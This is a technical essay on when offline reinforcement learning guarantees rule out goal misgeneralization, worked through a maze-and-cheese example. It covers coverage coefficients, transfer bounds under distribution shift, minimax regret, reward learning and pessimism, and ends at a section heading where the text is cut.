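The guarantee for a Bayesian learner requires the data to cover the policy that is best on average over the posterior, in addition to the optimal policy.

In return, the learner can adapt after training. Ni and colleagues test this with two slot-machine arms, one of which never appears in the log. The recorded arm pays half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses that arm. Their Bayesian agent, which has 100 pulls, briefly tries the other arm, losing a little if it is worse and gaining much more if it is better. Similarly, a mouse with several attempts at a deployment level could go to the corner, find nothing and then look for the cheese.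 But it would have to receive rewards in deployment, and its first mistake would have to be tolerable.

### The choice of features

Feature coverage can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite, because it assumes that the learner's functions depend on particular features. If the designer chooses the wrong features, the coefficient can be misleading.

Suppose the designer lists only one feature, whether the mouse reached the cheese. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the average squared feature is 1, and so is the coefficient for the cheese policy in deployment. That value would indicate perfect coverage, even though no training level separates the cheese from the corner. The calculation is correct for a learner that can't represent a reward for reaching the corner, but a neural network that takes the whole maze as input can represent one.

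Now suppose the designer lists three features: reaching the cheese, reaching the corner and reaching something yellow. If, in training, all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, the first and third features are always equal. In a deployment with white cheese, the coefficient is then infinite for every α, even though the two-feature calculation gave about 10 for α = 0.1.

Adding a feature can raise the coefficient but never lower it, because the learner's functions can then differ in one more way. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the coefficient is infinite whenever the policy visits a pair missing from the data. A short list of features is more likely to give a finite coefficient, but may leave out the proxy the agent learns.

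Uehara and Sun show that in low-rank environments a learner can succeed without knowing the true features if the data cover a good policy in terms of those features. But the designer still can't calculate that coverage without knowing the features.

Unlike a bound on the density ratio, a bound on feature coverage applies only to objectives that the chosen features can express.

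## What changes when the data vary over environments?

Most of the coefficients so far describe how well data cover a policy's behaviour while the mix of levels stays the same. Goal misgeneralization shows up when the mix changes. Write P_train(θ) and P_deploy(θ) for the probabilities of a level θ in training and in deployment. The level ratio is

κ = max over θ of P_deploy(θ) / P_train(θ)

If the state includes the level, the concentrability coefficient in deployment is at most κ times the largest coefficient within any single level. This is because a policy's occupancy of a state-action pair is the probability of the level times the share of time the policy spends on that pair within the level, and the data distribution factors in the same way. In the running example, κ is 100. A log in which each branch is taken half the time has a coefficient of 2 for the cheese policy on distinguishing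 levels, so the product is 200, the ratio found earlier. Log A has a coefficient of 10 on those levels, so the product is 1,000.

κ is 100 when deployment draws distinguishing levels in the same relative proportions as training. Suppose deployment always puts the cheese by the far wall, but only a tenth of the distinguishing levels in training do so. Then κ is 1,000, although α and β are unchanged. For any proxy objective, κ is at least β/α, because no group of levels is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in training.

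### The transfer bound

Let G(π, θ) be the regret of policy π on level θ. It is never negative, because no policy can beat the best one for that level, so the change-of-measure lemma applies with regret in place of the error:

deployment regret = Σ P_deploy(θ) G(π, θ) ≤ κ Σ P_train(θ) G(π, θ) = κ × training regret

This transfer bound follows directly from the lemma. The same inequality appears in supervised learning. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, give it as the standard bound for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing but the right prediction for each input does not. The matching assumption for the mouse is that a given maze has the same layout and rewards in deployment as in training. They also note that such ratios are called concentrability coefficients in offline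 reinforcement learning. According to *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a finite limit on the ratio is a standard assumption in that literature.

The transfer bound uses the finished policy's true training regret, not an estimate, and κ is the same for every policy because no policy can change how often a level occurs. The bound therefore needs neither pessimism nor a maximum over policies. Earlier guarantees needed one or the other because the learner compared estimated returns and might choose a policy whose return it had overestimated. The difficult part is reducing the training regret, which still requires exploration or good coverage within the levels.

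The bound also holds whatever goal the policy pursues, so the same limit applies to a mouse that seeks the corner and to one that gets lost in large mazes.

Robotics researchers use a version of this argument for domain randomization, which means training a robot in many randomly varied simulators in the hope that one resembles the real world. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) assume that the real environment is one of M simulators and that training picks among them uniformly. Deployment then puts all its probability on one simulator, which had a 1/M share of training, so κ = M. If some policy has regret of at most C on every simulator, the policy with the best average return has average regret of at most C, and therefore regret of at most MC in the real environment.

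### How low must training regret go?

A mouse that always checks the corner first still finds the cheese when it is elsewhere, but the detour takes so long that discounting cuts the reward from 1 to 0.2. This proxy loses 0.8 reward on each distinguishing level and none on other levels. The table also includes mice that check the corner first on only some of the distinguishing levels.

| Share of distinguishing levels on which the mouse checks the corner first | Training regret | Deployment regret |
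|---|---|---|
| All | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| One in ten | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the designer trains until regret is at most 0.01, the transfer bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so every mouse in the table is a possible result. Training to 0.004 lowers the bound to 0.4, which rules out the mouse that always checks the corner first, but not one that does so half the time. To guarantee a deployment regret of at most 0.05, the designer would have to train to 0.0005, and even then the result could be a mouse that checks the corner first on one distinguishing level in 16.

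A policy's regret in deployment also depends on which levels it follows the proxy on. For example, the mouse in the second row might check the corner only when it can't see the cheese from its starting square. If deployment consisted entirely of such levels, its regret would be 0.8 again. The bound allows for this, because κ would then be 200.

The earlier theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that the transfer bound can't be improved much. When α is no larger than ε, training to within ε of the best return may output a policy that loses more than βC in deployment, where C is the loss that defines a distinguishing level. If α = ε and the level ratio κ has its smallest possible value, β/α, the transfer bound is κε = β. This differs from βC only by the factor C, which can be close to 1. The theorem doesn't apply when α exceeds ε, but a policy can still follow the proxy on some distinguishing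 levels. If it loses 1 each time, it can do so on a fraction ε/α of those levels and remain within ε of the best return.

The bound is much looser when regret is spread evenly across levels. A clumsy mouse that loses 0.004 on every level also loses 0.004 in deployment, although the bound is 0.4. For a given κ, if no single level is very common, the worst deployment distribution puts all its weight on the 1/κ share of training levels where the policy does worst. With κ = 100, the worst-case deployment regret is therefore the average regret on the worst 1 per cent of training levels. That average is 0.004 for the clumsy mouse and 0.4 for the mouse that checks the corner half the time, although both have the same overall training regret.

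### A guarantee for every mix of levels

As κ grows, the worst 1/κ share of levels shrinks towards the single worst level. Minimax regret is the limiting case, which measures a policy by its largest expected regret over all possible distributions of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any α, β and κ.

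1. An average can't exceed the largest value in it. The distribution that is worst for a policy therefore puts all its weight on the level where the policy's regret is highest.
2. If a policy can see which level it is on, it can behave optimally on each one. So the smallest possible value of the largest regret is 0.
3. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.
4. Its average regret is then at most ε under any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

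With ε = 0.01, this standard excludes all the mice in the table that ever check the corner first, because each has a regret of 0.8 on at least one level. When κ = 100, ordinary training would need a regret of 0.0001 to guarantee a deployment regret of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every distribution of levels must meet the minimax standard. A designer who knows nothing about the mix of levels in deployment therefore needs this standard, but one who can put a limit on κ can use a weaker one.

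In practice, training methods treat minimax regret as a game. An adversary proposes levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. The game is at equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent can solve every solvable level if the game reaches equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions.

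The adversary maximizes regret because minimizing return would lead it to unsolvable levels. Suppose some mazes have the cheese walled off. Every policy gets a return of 0 there, so an adversary that minimized return would choose those mazes, and the corner policy would look as good as any other. Regret is also 0 in those mazes, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids them.

The guarantee depends on three things a designer may not have, one of which is access to distinguishing levels. An adversary that can only replay levels from the original generator can raise the share of distinguishing levels in training if α is 0.01, but not if α is 0. An adversary that can move the cheese can create these levels even when α is 0.

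The reward must also be correct on rare levels. If a faulty sensor rewards the mouse for reaching an empty corner, the adversary will compute high regret for levels where the mouse goes to the cheese, and training will teach it to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases like this.

Finally, the adversary needs an estimate of the best possible return to identify levels with high regret. If it always comes within η of the highest regret available, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + η, but η can be large. One estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues test takes the highest return recorded on a level during training and subtracts the policy's current return there. If the mouse has gone to the corner every time, both returns are 0, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 1. Their practical methods produced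 misgeneralizing agents in some cases.

### Training on a finite sample of levels

The transfer bound uses regret averaged over the whole training distribution, but a learner sees only a sample of levels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an offline learner with records from n levels, drawn independently from one distribution. For each policy, the learner makes a pessimistic estimate of the return on each level, using only that level's records. It then picks the policy with the highest average estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret on new levels from the same distribution is at most

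7 √( 2 log(6N/δ) / n ) + (2/n) Σᵢ Σₕ E_{i,π*}[Γᵢₕ]

N is roughly the number of meaningfully different policies in the class. Γᵢₕ is the penalty for uncertainty at step h on level i, as in pessimistic value iteration, and E_{i,π*} is the average over the paths that π* takes on that level. π* is the policy with the highest average return over the distribution of levels.

The left-hand term depends on the number of levels and would be the same in supervised learning. The right-hand term depends on how well the records cover the best policy within each level. Wang and colleagues show that in linear environments where the log covers every feature direction, with n levels and K recorded runs per level, the terms shrink as 1/√n and 1/√K respectively. More runs on the same levels reduce only the right-hand term, so a million runs through the same ten mazes would not reduce the error that comes from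 having only ten mazes.

The paper also analyses an algorithm that updates one policy from level to level instead of keeping a separate model for each. The left-hand term of its guarantee depends on the number of actions, not the number of policies. However, the algorithm outputs one of the n policies it has passed through, chosen at random, and the guarantee holds with a probability of only two thirds.

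If the mouse can see the whole maze, the best policy on average is also the best on every level, and the deployment regret is at most κ times this bound. For 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues' formula requires about 115,000 levels to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 on new training levels, even if the coverage term is zero. To guarantee the same regret in deployment when κ = 100, the training regret must be 100 times smaller. The error shrinks as 1/√n, so this takes 10,000 times as many levels, or about 1.15 billion.

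The mouse's problem is much easier than the general one, because some policy gets the cheese on every level. Suppose we can tell from the records whether each of the 1,000 policies would succeed on each sampled level, and the learner rejects any policy that fails even once. A policy that fails on more than one level in 1,000 succeeds on all n sampled levels with probability at most 0.999ⁿ. About 10,000 levels are therefore enough to eliminate all such policies with 95 per cent confidence, and the deployment regret is at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Roughly 100 of those levels will be distinguishing, and the corner policy fails on all of them.

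### Data that do not record the level

Wang and colleagues' learner requires each record to be labeled with the level it came from. Their example of what can go wrong without these labels can be retold as a mouse choosing among three branches of a maze. The maze is one of two equally common kinds, which look the same to the mouse.

| Branch | Reward in the first kind | Reward in the second kind | True average | Where the log took this branch | Average reward in the log |
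|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 | 0 | First kind only | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | First kind only, rarely | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | 0 | Second kind only | 1 |

The logged mouse evidently knew which maze it was in, since it nearly always chose well. If the log doesn't record which kind of maze each record came from, the left and right branches both appear to be worth 1. A learner that trusts these averages will choose one of them and earn 0 on average, when the middle branch would have earned 0.5.

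More records wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues prove that a merged log looks exactly like a log from one "average" environment, where the reward for each action is weighted by how often that action appears in the log on each level. A pessimistic learner converges to the best policy for this average environment, so it has the same problem. Pessimism doesn't correct the misleading estimates because it protects against estimates based on few records, and these are based on many.

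With labels, the learner could tell that the log has no record of the left branch in the second kind of maze or of the right branch in the first. To choose the middle branch, it would also need records of that branch in the second kind of maze, where it leads to a reward, and the log has none. This gap makes the coverage term in Wang and colleagues' bound large.

This happens even though the level ratio is 1, since the two kinds of maze are equally common in training and deployment. The problem comes from the link between the level and the logged action. If the mouse could see which kind of maze it was in, the same log would perfectly cover the best policy, which would go left in the first kind and right in the second, and earn 1 every time.

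### Levels that never occur in training

If deployment includes even one level with zero probability in training, κ is infinite and the transfer bound gives no guarantee. The policy may still do well there, but its training regret contains no information about that level.

Simulators in robotics often draw a quantity such as friction from a continuous range, so the chance of drawing the real robot's exact friction is zero. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming smoothness, meaning that a policy's return differs between two similar environments by at most L times the distance between them. They can then use all the simulated environments within a distance r of the real one. Their bound divides the regret by the probability of drawing one of those environments and adds Lr.

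Suppose friction in training is uniform between 0 and 1, the real value is 0.5, L is 1, and the regret in the numerator is 0.001. With r = 0.022, training draws a value within r of the real one 4.4 per cent of the time, and the bound is 0.001/0.044 + 0.022, or about 0.045. A smaller r would reduce the added term but leave fewer simulators to learn from. Chen and colleagues show that without smoothness, the regret can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, the worst possible rate.

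It is reasonable to assume that a policy's return changes smoothly with friction, but not when the policy may have learned an unintended objective. Moving the cheese a few squares from the corner barely changes the maze, yet the return of a policy that goes to the corner can fall from 1 to 0. Assuming that returns change smoothly with the cheese's position would rule out this failure by assumption.

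Another approach is to bring the training distribution closer to deployment. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies methods that fit the distribution of simulators to records from the real system. It proves that the fitted distribution concentrates on the true settings as the records accumulate, if the simulator can reproduce the real system and the records are enough to identify it. For a finite set of M simulators, this would move κ from M towards 1. But the method requires deployment data before training, so it can't prepare an agent for a change that nobody has recorded.

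### Agents that cannot tell which level they are on

The regret on a level compares a policy with the best policy for that level, which is fair only if the agent can tell which level it is on. In the single-fork example, if the mouse can't see the cheese, the best it can do in training is to take the corner branch every time, which gives a regret of 0.01. No amount of training can reduce this, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it irreducible regret. The transfer bound still holds, but with κ = 100 it only limits the deployment regret to 1, which is the regret the mouse gets.

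In training, the corner branch is the right choice for a mouse that wants cheese and can't see it, so this failure doesn't show that the mouse has learned the wrong objective.

The transfer bound fails if we compare the mouse with the best policy available to an agent that can't see the cheese. By that measure the mouse's shortfall in training is 0, so the bound would imply a shortfall of 0 in deployment too, but a policy that always took the other branch would earn 1 there. The bound fails because the shortfall can then be negative on individual levels. Compared with the policy that is best in deployment, the mouse gains on ordinary levels and loses on distinguishing ones.

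Hidden levels also weaken the minimax guarantee. At the fork, a mouse that can't see the cheese minimises its largest regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5 wherever the cheese is. In deployment, the mouse would have no regret if it always took the other branch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the guarantee worsens from ε to ε plus the difference between these two regrets, so the mouse's return may be 0.5 below the best.

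Irreducible regret on some levels can stop the agent from learning on others. Suppose that training also includes well-lit mazes, where the mouse can see the cheese but still misses it 40 per cent of the time. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the dark mazes, where the regret is 0.5 and can't be reduced, and the mouse will never practise in the well-lit ones. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that learning stagnates in this way. The paper's refined objective selects among the minimax policies, and the algorithm built for it continued to learn after training with the ordinary adversary had stalled.

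Memory can help if an episode lasts long enough for the mouse to find the corner empty and then try the other branch. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) studies policies that depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, and measures their regret on environments outside the training sample. For M simulators and an episode of H steps, Chen and colleagues prove that the total regret of the best policy with memory grows only as √H, so the average regret per step falls towards zero as H increases. Without memory, total regret can grow in proportion to H.

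If the simulators differ clearly, the regret grows even more slowly with H. Fickinger and colleagues tighten Chen and colleagues' bound for this case to order M³ log(MH). One factor of M is the level ratio, and the other two come from an upper bound on the number of steps a policy might need to identify its simulator.

These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the regret can again grow in proportion to H. For example, if the first wrong turn drops the mouse through a trapdoor, it can't go back and use what it learned.

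## Does coverage rule out the wrong objectives, or only the wrong behaviour?

The guarantees so far limit how much reward a policy loses, and they assume the recorded rewards are correct. An unintended objective is a mistake about the reward itself. To study such mistakes, suppose the learner has to infer a reward function from data and then find the policy that maximises it. The data may be enough to identify the intended objective, or only enough to produce the right behaviour, which often requires much less data.

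### Two errors in a learned reward

Write R for the intended reward and R̂ for the learned one, J and Ĵ for the returns they assign, π* for the best policy under R and π̂ for the best under R̂. Suppose the learner knows the transitions, so that only the reward can be wrong. The regret of π̂ splits into the same three brackets as for estimated returns, and the middle one, Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂), is again never positive. Each return is an average reward under an occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, so

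J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ( E_{d^π*}[R − R̂] + E_{d^π̂}[R̂ − R] ) / (1 − γ)

The average under d^π* is how much the learned reward undervalues the best policy, and single-policy coverage is enough to limit it. The average under d^π̂ is how much the learned reward overvalues the policy that maximises that reward. As before, limiting this second average requires either all-policy coverage or pessimism.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) uses pessimism for a learner that has a large log without rewards and can label only a few records. The learner fits a reward that is linear in known features, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty so that, with high probability, the learned reward never exceeds the true one. No policy's true return can then be lower than its return under the learned reward, so the overvaluation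 term drops out. The remaining terms are the uncertainty about rewards on the best policy's path and an error from the limited record of transitions, which labels can't reduce.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a coefficient for each requirement, in problems with one decision per situation x. For a policy π that always takes the same action in the same situation,

C(π) = E_x[ 1 / π_D(π(x) | x) ]

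where π_D is the policy that collected the data. The other coefficient depends on the set F of candidate rewards:

C_F = E_x[ max over a in A_F(x) of 1 / π_D(a | x) ]

Here A_F(x) contains only the actions that at least one candidate ranks highest in x. Let ε_D be the root mean square error of the learned reward on the data, after subtracting the average error in each situation. A learner that maximises the learned reward has regret at most 2ε_D√(C_F − 1), and a pessimistic learner has regret at most 2ε_D√(C(π*) − 1).

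In log A from the forked maze, the mouse took the corner branch nine times in ten. For the cheese policy, C(π) is 0.99/0.9 + 0.01/0.1 = 1.2. If F contains rewards that favour either branch on every level, C_F is 10. If F contains only "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", which disagree only on distinguishing levels, C_F falls to 1.2, and the bound for the learner without pessimism drops from 6ε_D to about 0.9ε_D. So the designer only has to cover what the mouse would do under each objective it might plausibly learn, rather than everything it could do.

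That saving applies to the training mix of levels, but in deployment every level is distinguishing, so C_F is 10 for both sets of candidates. The mean squared error can also be 100 times as large, which raises the bound to 60 times the training error. Pessimism is also hard to use in practice because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the learner must know π_D and have a usable bound on its own error.

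### Good behaviour with the objective still unknown

Suppose a log contains many visits to a bowl of grain and none to a sealed box. Two reward functions fit the log equally well. Both assign the grain a reward of 0.8, but the intended function assigns the box 0 and the other assigns it 1.

A learner that settles on the rival reward function opens the box and has a regret of 0.8. The rival values the best policy correctly but overvalues the chosen policy by 1. The middle bracket is −0.2, which brings the total to 0.8. A pessimistic learner compares the worst cases, 0.8 for the grain and 0 for the box, so it takes the grain and has no regret. A million more visits to the grain would not change its choice, and both reward functions would still fit the data.

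The mouse has a harder problem if the cheese is always in the corner during training but elsewhere in deployment. Every walk in the log that reaches either the cheese or the corner reaches both. Suppose there is also a bowl of grain that the log does cover.

| Option in deployment | Covered by the log | Value under the intended objective | Value under the proxy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
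| Cheese | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grain | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Pessimism sends the mouse to the grain, with a regret of 0.4. This is cautious behaviour, but it isn't what the designer wanted. Without the grain, the cheese and the corner have the same worst case, and a learner that has to pick one has no reason to prefer the cheese. (If it can randomise, it will toss a coin, which guarantees 0.5.)

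The two examples differ in whether the data cover the best policy. In the box example they do, so single-policy coverage and pessimism are enough for good behaviour even though the objective remains ambiguous. In the mouse example they don't, and the ambiguity reduces the reward earned.

### What labels can recover

Labelling more of the log helps only if the log contains the right behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measure this by comparing the features of the best policy with those of the records that the learner might label. Their coefficient is the smallest c for which

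uᵀ Λ_π* u ≤ c · uᵀ Λ_ν u for every direction u

where Λ is the feature matrix used earlier for feature coverage and ν is any chosen weighting of the records. If the best policy uses a feature direction that the log lacks, no finite c exists. In that case, Zhang and colleagues note, no strategy for choosing labels can recover the missing direction. With the cheese always in the corner, for example, even a million labels would reveal only the sum of the weights on reaching the cheese and reaching the corner.

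If 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing and the walks on them are evenly divided between cheese and corner, c is about 100 when ν weights all records equally. If ν instead puts all its weight on the distinguishing levels, c is 2. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the number of labels is proportional to c, so careful labelling needs about a fiftieth as many. The designer has to include the corner among the features, but doesn't need to suspect it in advance. After a few labels on ordinary levels, the difference between the weights is the most uncertain part of the estimate, and the distinguishing walks are the ones that reduce this uncertainty.

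Zhang and colleagues' practical method labels records that have uncertain rewards and can lead the agent to states that currently look valuable. In an environment with 48 states and a log of 4,096 transitions, it needed 12 labels to reach 95 per cent of the return achievable with every reward labelled, while random labelling needed 132. Careful labelling can therefore compensate for rare evidence, but somebody still has to generate the rare levels.

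The kind of label also matters. Many systems learn rewards from comparisons between two actions in the same situation. Lee and colleagues compare fitting the difference in reward between the two actions with fitting the rewards themselves. Taking the difference cancels anything that adds equally to both rewards, such as a bonus for being in a well-lit maze. But the difference carries no information if the two actions are always the same.

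That is the case in log B, where the mouse always took the corner branch. Comparing walks on different levels was enough to find both feature weights, but comparing walks on the same level would give no information about them, because those walks always have the same features. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, fitting individual rewards also did better than fitting differences when informative comparisons were rare and no situation-wide bonus distorted the rewards. As the bonus grew, fitting differences did better.

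### Labels for whole runs

A designer may know only how well a whole run went. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner that sees the total reward of each run of H steps and fits a reward for every step, so that the fitted rewards add up to the recorded totals. One might expect this to require coverage of whole trajectories, where the ratio can grow exponentially with H. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of state-action pairs is enough. With n runs, totals between 0 and 1 and a set 𝓡 of candidate rewards that includes the true one, the error in any policy's return is at most about

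H^{3/2} · √( C_π log(|𝓡|/δ) / n )

where C_π is the largest state-action ratio at any step.

The difficulty is that errors at different steps can cancel in the recorded runs and then add up under a new policy. The proof rules this out with the Markov property:

1. Take a junction that many recorded runs pass through. Given that a run reaches the junction, its route in is independent of its route out.
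2. If the accumulated error varied much between routes in, or between routes out, the error in the total would vary as well, and the fitted reward would not match the recorded totals.
3. A good match therefore means that the error on the way in is nearly the same for every common route, and that the error on the way out nearly cancels it.
4. A new policy may combine the routes differently, but its total error stays small. Junctions that are rare in the log could be exceptions, and the bound on C_π keeps them rare under the new policy.

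In the earlier one-state example with 20 steps, the trajectory ratio was about a million. Jia and colleagues replace it with H³C_π, which is 16,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 40 steps, the ratio is about a trillion and H³C_π is 128,000. As before, there is no such reduction in a maze whose branches never rejoin.

The theorem guarantees accurate returns, but the learned rewards can still be wrong. Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 too high for everything at step 1 and 0.5 too low for everything at step 2. The errors cancel in every trajectory's total reward, so every policy's return is correct.

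Jia and colleagues' guarantee requires all-policy coverage if the learner first fixes one reward function and then passes it to an offline algorithm. This holds for any offline algorithm, because even a pessimistic one treats the fitted rewards as if they had been observed. To need only single-policy coverage, the learner must also be pessimistic about the reward, by considering for each policy the rewards that still fit the data.

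### When the data replace the objective

If pessimism and coverage can produce good behaviour under an ambiguous reward, they might also do so under a wrong one. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, on 15 datasets of simulated robots that run or hop and on 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. They used ten random seeds per setting and tested each final policy over 50 episodes.

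Many of these agents performed well. On several datasets for the hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than both the policy that collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. In some cases they beat agents trained on the true rewards.

Li and colleagues score each dataset by dividing an estimate of the best possible return by the gap between that estimate and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. With ATAC, one of the pessimistic algorithms, the score was infinite for the expert datasets of the hopper and a two-legged walker, because even the least successful wrong reward produced a policy as good as the estimated optimum.

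A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward without leaving the situations that the data cover. In many datasets, the policies that satisfy this constraint are good ones. For example, recording stops when the hopper falls, so a policy can stay within the data indefinitely only by keeping it upright.

Assigning low rewards outside the data can overcome a reversed reward. Suppose hopping forward earns 0.5 per step, so the reversed reward is −0.5. With γ = 0.9, hopping forever is worth −5. If the algorithm assigns the lowest possible reward, −1 per step, to everything outside the data, then falling is worth about −10 and the agent keeps hopping. This result depends on how the log represents a fall. If the log recorded that the episode ended there with no further loss, falling would be worth about 0 and the agent would fall at once.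 Li and colleagues removed these final transitions when they trained the hopper and the walker on wrong rewards.

The effect disappeared where the data left the agent more freedom. Some hopper and walker datasets came from many different policies, so the agent had several ways to stay within the data. On these datasets, wrong rewards generally led to worse results than true ones. In the datasets for the half-cheetah, a running robot, every run lasted 1,000 steps, so staying within the data didn't favour good runs. In most cases, agents with wrong rewards at best roughly matched imitation. The algorithm also mattered. CQL, a popular offline method, failed almost completely on the walker with wrong rewards.

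The same thing can happen to the mouse. Suppose its log includes distinguishing levels, and the mouse treats each walk on them as a separate unknown and assigns a reward of −1 to any walk not in the log. The table shows where the mouse goes on those levels.

| Walks in the log | Labels from the intended objective | Labels from the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| All to the cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
| Half to the cheese, half to the corner | Cheese | Corner |
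| All to the corner | Corner | Corner |

When all the walks go to one place, the choice of labels has no effect, and the coverage of the data determines the learned behaviour. The reward affects that behaviour only with the mixed log, which is also the most diverse by the usual measures because it covers both policies. Whether diversity helps or harms therefore depends on whether the labels are right. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a more diverse dataset can reduce performance when good rewards are not available. They also warn that data can be biased towards bad behaviour, which even the right reward doesn't correct.

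This weakens any inference from an agent's behaviour to its objective. An observer who saw only the first row of the table couldn't tell which reward the mouse had learned from. As a check, Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as well as the true one. If performance hardly changes, the data are determining the behaviour, and success is weak evidence of what the agent learned from the reward. The mice that ran to the empty corner in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had learned online, so they had no fixed log to stay within.

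### Pessimism over objectives

A designer can also apply pessimism directly to the stated objective. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the intended one, but only for the environments the designer had in mind. A candidate reward remains plausible if an agent following the written reward in those environments would have behaved well by the candidate's standard. In a new environment, the agent plans cautiously, taking all the plausible rewards into account. In their example, the designer never considered lava, so the written reward is not reliable evidence about whether to cross it, and a cautious agent goes around.

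If the designer had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, in mazes where the cheese was always there, this method would keep "reach the cheese" among the plausible objectives. In deployment the mouse would then face the table with the grain. It wouldn't confidently pursue the proxy, but it wouldn't discover that the cheese was the goal either.

The worst case also depends on constants added to the rewards, which no behaviour can reveal. Adding 1 to every value under the proxy in that table leaves the proxy's ranking of the options unchanged, but the worst cases become 1 for the cheese, 0 for the corner and 0.6 for the grain, so a pessimistic mouse now goes to the cheese. An unknown constant is harmless for an agent that maximises a single reward, but not for one that compares several. Worst-case regret avoids this problem because adding a constant doesn't change regret. It is still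 sensitive to scale, and tripling the original proxy values makes the corner the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

### Choosing environments to identify the objective

If a fixed log can't separate two objectives, the learner might ask for environments that do. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider an agent that does a series of tasks for one person. The person has a fixed reward between −1 and 1 for each state, which the agent doesn't know. Each task adds its own known reward, and the person can demonstrate the best behaviour for the sum.

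When the agent can design the tasks, it can find the unknown rewards by binary search. In every state, the person can either stay forever or move to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays even when the task subtracts 0.5 from a state's reward, the state must be worth at least 0.5, and the next task subtracts 0.75. Each demonstration covers every state and halves the uncertainty about each reward, so ten demonstrations determine all the rewards to within 0.001, however many states there are. Amin and Singh had already shown in 2016 that a similar search works when the agent can change only the environment and not the task's reward.

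Ten well-chosen tasks can thus identify an unknown reward that a million mazes with the cheese in the corner cannot, because each task requires a choice that depends on that reward.

Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. In the other setting that Amin and colleagues study, the tasks arrive in any order, possibly the worst one. The agent proposes a policy for each, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps a region of possible rewards, shaped like an ellipsoid, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre. With d unknown numbers, the agent makes at most

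2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For two features and ε = 0.1, that is 48.

This bound guarantees good behaviour without guaranteeing that the agent identifies the reward. If every task is a maze with the cheese in the corner, the agent may perform perfectly after one demonstration without learning whether the goal is the cheese or the corner. When the cheese moves, the agent may still go to the corner, which counts as one of the 48 mistakes. The bound doesn't limit how late a mistake can come, and it relies on a person who notices the mistake and can tolerate it. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent has identified the reward to within ε once no possible task could lead it into another mistake. But an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't bring this about.

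An intermediate case between these settings is a fixed environment in which the agent can choose only the task's reward. Amin and colleagues define a diversity score for this case called spread, which measures how much the features of the available policies vary around their average in the direction where they vary least (formally, the smallest singular value of the centred feature matrix). If the spread is positive, a suitable series of task rewards can identify the unknown reward, with an error inversely proportional to the spread.

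Suppose the mouse can go to the cheese, go to the corner or stay where it is. When the cheese is in the corner, the available features are (1, 1) and (0, 0), which don't vary in the direction (1, −1). The spread is therefore 0, and no task reward can separate the cheese from the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the spread is about 0.58 and the bound on the error is about 1.7ε.

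Unlike the level ratio, the spread doesn't depend on how often a level occurs. One distinguishing maze is enough if the designer can set one task after another in it. Frequency does matter for a learner that averages over randomly drawn levels, but Amin and colleagues assume a learner that keeps track of every reward still consistent with the demonstrations, and a person who demonstrates optimal behaviour. Their results therefore establish what can be inferred from the data, and an ordinary training algorithm may learn less.

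### Ambiguities that survive full coverage

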